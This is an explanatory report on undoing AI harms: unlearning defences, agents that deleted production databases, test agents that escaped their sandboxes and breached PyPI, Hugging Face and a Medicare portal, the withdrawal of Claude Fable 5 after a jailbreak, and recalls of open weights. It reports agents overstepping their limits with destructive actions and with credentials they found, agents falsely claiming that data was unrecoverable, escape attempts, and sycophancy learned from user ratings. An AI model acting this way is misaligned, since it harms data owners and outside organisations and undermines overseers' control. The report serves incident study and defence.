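In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make it harder for a model to learn forbidden material. They train a throwaway copy on a sample of that material and note which internal units become more active. They then train the original model so that these units respond very little to small changes. Further training on similar material should then receive only a weak signal.

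The researchers tested sealing against ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. In one test, they tried to restore hazardous knowledge to a model with 7 billion weights by training it on documents that the defence hadn't used. After 125 updates, the model answered 34% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 65% without a defence. On cybersecurity, the figures were 30% and 44%. Guessing would score about 25%. With the best existing defences, the model scored 35% on biology and 31% on cybersecurity, so sealing was only slightly better.

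The other test used facts about invented authors and six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Sealing usually ranked first or second among the defences, but it didn't clearly help the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the attacker's facts differed from the defender's. With sealing, that model scored 93 out of 100 for reproducing the forbidden answers, compared with 91 without any defence. When both sides used the same facts, the score fell to 45, but a developer is unlikely to have the attacker's exact data in advance.

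In the test with invented authors, Li and colleagues chose the size of the attacker's training steps using the undefended model, then used the same size on the defended ones. An attacker who adjusted it to the sealed model might do better. The attacker might also try rewriting the weights. Sealing works by weakening the training signal, and Rosati and colleagues showed that rewriting the weights can make a model learn faster without changing its behaviour.

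## Recorded incidents: what was restored after agents acted without permission

Researchers who test undo methods know what each agent has changed, and they usually have a copy of the earlier state. A company whose agent unexpectedly deletes a live database has to find out what is missing, whether a copy exists and who has it, often while its customers are waiting.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data "manually", but in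 IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (Hurley, 2026), Replit's spokesman also credits saved checkpoints and attributes the agent's claim to hallucination.

Lemkin had his data back by 23 July, when Fortune reported the case, and these accounts mention no lasting loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund, NDTV (2025) reported. Masad also said, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that customers can restore a whole project with one click. Such a restore erases any work done after the restore point, but there should be little of it during a freeze.

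Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and made the agent search the company's documentation before telling a user what it can restore. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the past seven days.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted a storage volume to try to fix a credential problem in a test environment. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the nine-second deletion also erased the backups that Railway, the company's cloud provider, stored with it. PocketOS seemed at first to have lost months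 of data for good.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Early coverage relied on this post. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover it. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss".

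These reports are out of date. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the customer as "back up with all their data". Railway has an interest in saying this, but Crane had publicly attacked the company and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to confirm a recovery that hadn't happened. It is less certain that all the data was recovered, since that claim comes from Railway.

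The recovery took about three days and could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. The firms had been running on the old backup in the meantime, so somebody presumably had to combine Friday's database with the bookings they had entered since. Crane had already found that his newest customers were in the billing system but missing from the restored database, and he expected the clean-up to take weeks.

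Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for PocketOS, but he writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, which suggests that at least some of the backups in the headlines had survived.

In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer asks for any snapshot from before the evening of 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that a deletion made through the company's API is immediate and permanent. Nothing indicates that an agent caused this loss. But if Railway kept disaster backups of every volume, as Abdelwahab describes, it may have had a copy of this one too. The employee may not have known about it, or the company may not have offered that kind of recovery to everyone.

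At the time, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but programs and agents could not cancel theirs. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to programs and agents, and it also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough time to cancel.

### Two less certain cases

The developer of a personal web project reported a similar deletion in July 2026. The public account comes from his Reddit post, which the Russian news site SecurityLab summarised. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his live database at Supabase, a hosting service, and allowed it to fix problems with the database's structure. The agent wrongly treated the live database as disposable and reset all 22 tables within about ten minutes. Because the developer had granted this access, the reset was more a mistake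 than an unauthorised act.

The reset deleted the site's user accounts, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing from the rebuilt database because the agent had used an outdated plan that didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, then had to rebuild part of the site and refill the database. SecurityLab doesn't report how long this took.

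The Swedish broadcaster TV4 has confirmed that the finished edit of its reality show *The Challenge* is gone, but not that an AI agent deleted it. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who blamed an AI agent with access to the server of Mastiff, the production company. *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, from the Russian news site The Insider, describes how TV4's explanation changed. TV4 first cited a technical fault. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and TV4 finally announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". TV4 has kept the details of that investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. On this evidence, it would be wrong to count the case as an agent's mistake.

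Mastiff's backup system failed, but the raw footage survived, so the crew can edit the season again, though the new edit will differ from the lost one. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

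### Removing code and replacing credentials

When an agent deletes data inside one company, the victim and the agent's operator usually work together to repair the damage. In several incidents of 2026, however, agents reached the systems of organisations that had never dealt with them. These organisations had to remove whatever the agents had left behind and replace any credentials the agents had taken, but neither step could retrieve information the agents had seen.

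One incident began with a security exercise for Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercise connected to the internet. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install code. According to the security company Sophos, the package was available for about an hour and reached 15 systems. One of these belonged to another security company, which automatically installs new packages to check them. The code stole credentials there and used them to get further into the company's network.

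Removing the package from the registry stopped further installs from there, but the 15 systems that already had it were still affected, and their owners each had to find and remove the code themselves. The security company also needed to replace the stolen credentials and check everything those credentials could open, because anyone with a working password could still get in after the package was deleted.

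The best-documented repair followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running two OpenAI models compromised part of the site's infrastructure while looking for answers to a test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 machines that process datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

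By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the weakness, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also replaced passwords and keys more widely as a precaution, informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. It did most of this without help from OpenAI, whose agents had caused the damage. OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact.

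Rebuilding a machine is slower than deleting the files an intruder is known to have added, but much safer, because some files may have been missed. Replacing credentials similarly avoids the need to find every copy. The agents had posted some credentials on an improvised message board for other agents, so deleting any one copy would have achieved little. When Hugging Face revoked a credential, every copy stopped working at once, because the company controlled the systems that the credential opened. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot disable the copies in this way.

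Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the agents had touched. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack data. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Providers could help victims recover by arranging exceptions to the filters in advance, although attackers would try to use those exceptions too.

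### Telling the victims

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role within about a day of noticing suspicious activity. In another incident, it took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that pays health and welfare benefits, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Because the portal handles statistics, the files did not necessarily contain patients' records.

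If the agents only read the files, there was nothing in the portal to restore. The agency still needed to know which files they had opened, whether anyone was at risk and which passwords to change, all of which are harder to find out after a delay of 84 days. An agency that deleted its logs after 30 days, as OpenAI normally does with its abuse-detection logs, would have lost its record of the break-in almost eight weeks before learning of it.

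Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, and expected to notify more. Some agents had altered outside websites, including public wiki pages, which they used as message boards and which later needed cleaning up. Wiki pages are probably among the easiest things to repair, because most wikis keep every earlier version.

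Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had changed another company's internal systems during a test. It has not named the company or explained what the model changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone restored the systems.

### What nobody could take back

Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, but agents run by OpenAI had already obtained the contents of its private repositories. Exact restoration is possible only if no outsider has seen the change, and here the outsiders had also made copies. Hugging Face is still better placed than most victims of theft, because OpenAI can search its own systems for what the agents downloaded. A request to delete the copies therefore has a reasonable chance of success, though some may remain, since at least some of the data passed through an outside web service on its way to the agents.

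Hugging Face also needed time to establish what the agents had seen. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the company's account developed. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the break-in had affected customers. On 27 July it added findings about customers' content, and it later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. A single notice on the first day would have given customers an incomplete picture.

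Publication is usually worse than a leak to one known party. OpenAI found 53 cases in which images that ChatGPT users had provided ended up on image-hosting sites. The sites can delete the images but not the copies that visitors saved.

Retracting false information does not undo what people have already done in response to it. According to The Insider, Anthropic has reported that Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder and that its agents submitted 20 incomplete and false visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic could ask the department to discard the forms and could retract the tip, but a retraction would not return any hours detectives had spent on it or help anyone they had questioned because of it.

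### Copies the agent could not delete

Replit and Railway both held copies that their customers' agents had not deleted. Crane had relied on backups stored in the same volume as the live data, and he argues that such copies should not be called backups. Keeping more backups gives no extra protection against a command that can delete them all.

Before giving an agent access to anything valuable, a company could check whether the agent's credentials, or any others the agent might find, can also delete the backups. The company should try restoring a backup too. Mastiff's backup system did not work when the company needed it, and PocketOS's usable backup was three months old.

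Agents have been unreliable about whether backup copies exist. Replit's agent insisted that the data was gone. Cursor's agent called its deletion at PocketOS "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed it within days. Claude Opus 5 did better in the Supabase case, where it stopped and immediately told the developer that it had destroyed his database. That accurately described what it had done, but whether a deletion can be undone depends on backups that belong to other parties, which an agent often cannot see.

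The people involved were not much better informed. Railway couldn't answer Crane's question for more than a day, and its interface made the backups look unavailable. A false claim that recovery is impossible can lead the owner to stop looking or to start rebuilding at once. Rebuilding at once is risky because recovery can do further harm. It seems wiser to stop the agent, leave the storage alone and ask the provider what it holds, while keeping any temporary records separate so they can be merged later.

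### Slow detection

Crane and Lemkin noticed their losses quickly because their software stopped working. When an agent only reads or copies something, everything keeps working, so the victim may never notice. Effects that nobody can reverse are therefore often the hardest to detect.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
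| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a compromised internal server; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
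| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people in charge of incident response did not realise in early July how significant the agents' message board was, so they only repaired the server. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have meant losing some research time. By 20 July, OpenAI could only help limit the consequences of an attack that had ended a week earlier.

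Anthropic found its own incidents while reviewing transcripts of its past tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Without a break-in at another company, Anthropic might have taken much longer to learn about the package.

Developers who detect an incident early also need a working way to stop the agent. On 20 September, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes that a model in training had contacted an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

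### How common such incidents are

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents act without permission. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, many are not public, and most are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it can't be directly compared with the few cases in the news.

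An incident rate also depends on which runs it is measured over. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that six of them, in three incidents, led to unauthorised access, or about one run in 23,500. In tests of the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, a rate about 350 times as high. But in those tests the model couldn't complete its task without escaping, and the 1.5% is a rate of attempts, while the six earlier runs succeeded in gaining access. Neither rate applies to a company that uses an agent to answer customers' emails.

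Publicity also distorts the apparent recovery rate. Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases, and the owners restore 900 and permanently lose the other 100. If reporters cover 1% of the recoveries and 20% of the losses, readers will see nine recoveries and 20 losses. They would conclude that about 31% of deleted databases are restored, when the true share is 90%.

Cases in the news could also overstate an ordinary customer's chance of recovery, if providers make more effort for customers whose complaints spread widely. Crane, who had an audience, publicly named Railway's chief executive and had his data back in three days, while the customer in the support thread was told that the deletion was permanent.

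## Recorded withdrawals of hosted models

Withdrawing a hosted model is much simpler than restoring a database that an agent has deleted. The provider can stop answering requests at any time, whereas the database's owner has to find somebody with a copy. It is harder to cut off only the users who should lose access, and harder still to do anything about what users have already obtained.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

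Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The method seems to have been fairly ordinary. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who says the model refused to review code for security issues but would fix it. The remaining work took several manual steps.

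The US government learned of Amazon's report and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order, an export-control directive, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed available.

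The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. It argued that this did not justify withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release by a leading developer. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

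Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic chose the tests and wanted access to its model restored, and most of what is known about the government's side of the technical argument comes from Anthropic.

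On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and to other companies' cloud services later. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

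Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear which of these promises the government required. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the new safeguards as part of an agreement, while Anthropic presents its other commitments partly as a continuation of earlier work.

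A provider can restore a hosted model exactly because it still has the weights, but in this case tighter restrictions on the model were a condition of restoring access. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and within days some users complained about this and about refusals of basic biology questions.

### Fast but imprecise

Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the model within hours of receiving the order, which is about as quick as a withdrawal on this scale could be. It called this "recalling" the model, but customers had only used the model over a network, so there was nothing to retrieve from them.

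The imprecision came partly from the order. It covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it, and would have needlessly cut off Americans abroad. Checking identities would have helped only if the checks were extremely accurate. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, and a nationality check wrongly admits one foreigner in 1,000 and wrongly rejects one American in 100. Then 60,000 people keep access that the order forbids, and 400,000 Americans lose access that it allows. A complete shutdown leaves no foreigners with access but cuts off all 40 million Americans. A company that faces penalties for admitting foreigners but not for rejecting Americans will choose the shutdown.

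Even a perfect check on account holders would miss some of the model's users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many requests come from a company's internal tools and agents, which may be acting for a foreign employee who never logs in to Anthropic's service. Forrester adds that Anthropic would have needed the same assurance from its customers and from partners that host or resell the model.

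The order also did not distinguish between uses. The government seems to have worried about one way of getting cybersecurity help, but people who used Fable 5 to translate letters lost it too. The new classifier was a much narrower remedy, but Anthropic had to build it first. Withdrawing a whole model while engineers work on a filter can make sense if the danger in the meantime is serious enough, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it was.

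### Replacing a faulty version

OpenAI had an easier problem in April 2025 because it had an older version to restore. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to The Decoder (2025), one cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings in training.

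OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April. By the next day it had completed the rollback for free users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the rollback for paying users to finish within hours. The faulty version was in use for three to four days, and users had a working model throughout.

The rollback changed ChatGPT's future replies but did not undo earlier ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. The model replied with lines praising hunger. Someone with a real eating disorder could have taken such a reply seriously and kept it. The old replies can also influence the restored model. If a user continues a conversation from the weekend of the faulty update, the faulty version's flattery remains in the restored model's context.

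### The Cursor cut-off that never happened

OpenAI planned a much slower withdrawal of its models from Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for reasons unrelated to any model fault. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end the supply contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November.

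OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes Twitter and the AI developer xAI, and OpenAI accused both of breaking its terms before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but refused to supply new models during that period, including its forthcoming Astra.

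The cut-off did not take place. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Developers therefore ended up with more of OpenAI's models than before the dispute.

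The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI credits technical progress by both teams, but neither company has said what the protections are. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found a way to enforce its terms or decided that the business was worth the risk.

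The cut-off also may not have given much protection. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. This was considerate towards them, but OpenAI would have lost its contract with SpaceX, which it distrusted, while some of the same outputs still appeared in SpaceX's software.

### What survives a withdrawal

When a hosted model is withdrawn, customers keep whatever they saved. If a programmer used Fable 5 on 10 June to write part of a payroll system, the code still ran on 13 June. This is usually good. An organisation that used Mythos 5 to find a weakness in its network and repaired it does not become vulnerable again when it loses the model. But someone who had used the model to find a weakness in another organisation's network would also keep that knowledge.

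The provider may at least be able to find out who obtained what from the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data so that it can investigate bypasses. The model was three days old at the shutdown, so Anthropic should still have had records of every request. It could have looked for other people who had used Amazon's method and warned anyone whose software they had examined. After a deployment longer than 30 days, the earliest records would already have been deleted.

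The longest-lasting remnants of a withdrawn model are other models trained on its answers. In this practice, called *distillation*, a developer sends a hosted model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model runs on the developer's own computers and doesn't need the original. Closing the developer's account stops it from collecting more answers but doesn't affect the model it has already trained.

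This was part of the dispute over Cursor. Techzine reports that Musk acknowledged under oath in 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's data to train models in a way that broke OpenAI's terms. This admission is much stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation, but it doesn't establish how much data xAI used or how much its models improved as a result. Cutting off Cursor could not have removed anything those models had already learned. To remove it, xAI would probably have to retrain them without the data.

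Revocation can still make distillation more expensive if the provider detects it early. As an illustration, suppose a developer opens 1,000 accounts under false names, and each collects 500 answers a day:

| The provider closes the accounts after | Answers collected | Cost per answer, if each account costs £10 to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 million | 1p |
| 20 days | 10 million | 0.1p |

These figures exclude the price of the answers themselves. Faster detection makes the accounts ten times as expensive per answer, and a developer who needs 10 million answers has to open ten times as many accounts. But a penny per answer is a small expense for a company that spends millions on training, and if one million answers are enough, closing the accounts on the second day is too late. How quickly a provider notices therefore matters more than how quickly it can act afterwards.

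Unlike revocation alone, a contract may leave a customer owing damages after its access ends. This might be why OpenAI and SpaceX negotiated over outputs as well as access. A contract only helps against a known company with assets, not against people using 1,000 false names.

### Notice and fallback models

A provider that can stop a dangerous use in an afternoon can also stop a hospital's or a shop's software just as quickly. The recorded cases differ greatly in how much time users had to prepare. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes the ordinary retirement of old models in the last row, which is included for comparison.

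| Withdrawal | Notice | What users could use instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Older Claude models, or another company's | Returned after 19 days, with more refusals |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI announced it while it was happening | The previous version, automatically | The previous version stayed |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | Their own keys, or another company's models | OpenAI dropped the plan |
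| GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | Newer OpenAI models | Due on 11 December 2026 |

Forrester thinks the loss of Fable 5 did little damage to businesses, mainly because few had built it into their products in three days. This judgement is not a measurement, but it seems right. If the same order had come six months later, far more software would have stopped working. Cursor was also in a fairly comfortable position, since OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic, according to its chief executive, Michael Truell, in Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, a co-founder of Anthropic said the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reports.

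Notice protects users but also gives a suspect customer more time. If OpenAI was right to distrust SpaceX, its notice gave SpaceX another 76 days to collect answers. Withholding new models during that period was a sensible compromise, because existing users kept what they had while the potential loss stopped growing. Advance notice would not have suited the Fable case. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government apparently believed, announcing the withdrawal two months ahead would have encouraged people to use the bypass while they could.

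A fallback model helps most when notice is impossible, but switching to one can cause problems. OpenAI does not redirect requests for a retired model, so a program that still requests GPT-5 after 11 December will get an error. TecAdmin reports that switching from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement quadruples the price of input and raises the price of output by 150%, and that the new model doesn't support a setting that older programs may use. Redirecting requests automatically, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifier blocks one, keeps the software running, but a different model then does the work. If nobody reads the notice, people may not realise that the results have changed.

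Forrester therefore advises companies to list every process that depends on a particular model and to test a replacement before they need it. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company should check its promises to customers and its rules on handling data before it sends the work elsewhere. Both firms sell this kind of advice, but it is sound. Choosing the replacement is harder, because another American provider could receive the same kind of order, and Forrester argues that moving entirely to a foreign one only exchanges one government's control for another's. It suggests keeping foreign models as a backup and running some models locally. A model on the company's own computers is the safest fallback because nobody else can switch it off, which is also why it worries regulators.

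### Who controls the switch

Revocation also gives power to whoever can order it, and their motives may be mixed. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the planned withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive instrument. OpenAI's concern about its terms may have been sincere, given Musk's admission, but the decision would have hurt a competitor either way. Anthropic also blocked a maker of AI coding tools, Windsurf, in June 2025.

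Existing law gives little help to customers whose provider cuts them off. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

When a government orders a withdrawal, the worry is that the decision may be arbitrary. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The article calls for a predictable process with stable standards, but warns that companies could capture such a process to keep out competitors. It also predicts that countries that can lose access overnight will develop their own models or look for other suppliers. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass.

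No independent body decided whether the withdrawal was justified in either dispute. Anthropic negotiated with the department that had issued the order, and SpaceX with its supplier. Customers had no formal part in either negotiation, although they bore much of the inconvenience. An appeal that takes months would be useless against a 19-day suspension. A better arrangement might let an agency suspend a model at once, but end the suspension after a week unless the agency had given its evidence to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could examine secret evidence without publishing it and consider whether a narrower measure would be enough.

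The reviewer would need a standard for judging how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are correct, since much weaker models could do the same. The criteria seem sensible, but the companies drafting them would benefit from low scores, so someone else should probably decide how high a score justifies a shutdown.

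## Released weights: attempts at recall and what the law can order

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer decide who runs the model, whereas a provider that suspends a hosted model still can. The two best-known attempts to recall published weights both failed.

### LLaMA and WizardLM 2

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file pass pieces of it to each other. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, and GitHub removed a popular program for downloading the weights. But BitTorrent has no central server that Meta could have asked to delete the weights, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that its design prevents any one party from controlling it.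 The French company Mistral AI chose to publish its own model, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent.

LLaMA kept circulating. In July 2023 Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so most people no longer needed the leaked version. Meta's requests probably made LLaMA somewhat harder to find in the meantime, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted a model called WizardLM 2 a few hours after publishing it because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Skipping the test didn't mean that the model was dangerous, but Microsoft could no longer undo the release.

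*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reversal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have taken back. Users download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, or about 4,000 times an hour. If OpenAI had removed such a model after six hours at that rate, it would have prevented over 99% of the month's downloads from the official page, but about 25,000 downloads would already have happened.

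### How many copies survive

The best available count of copies comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. The average is 2.4 copies per model, but one producer's 192 models have more than nine each, about 1,800 in total, while the other models have about two each.

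10a Labs concludes that these models remain available whether or not the original is removed. This is plausible, but the company counted existing copies and did not test how many were left after a removal. The 2.4 figure is not an estimate of how many would survive a recall, because it excludes private copies, which the company could not count, and includes public copies that a site might delete along with the original.

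Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. If all three disappeared, about 3,960 copies would remain, still more than one per original on average, though some models would have none left. A hosting site could probably slow the spread more by acting against a few prolific accounts than by deleting originals one at a time.

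Hugging Face's recent removals seem much more limited than that. In early October 2026 it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one version and not others.

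Modifying a model also makes its copies harder to recognise. A site can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two modifications away from the original.

A better method would identify a model's ancestry from its weights or from a watermark. The UK AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that these techniques are useful, although people can get round them with some effort. It expects the main obstacle to be building them into the sites that distribute models.

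### What removal still achieves

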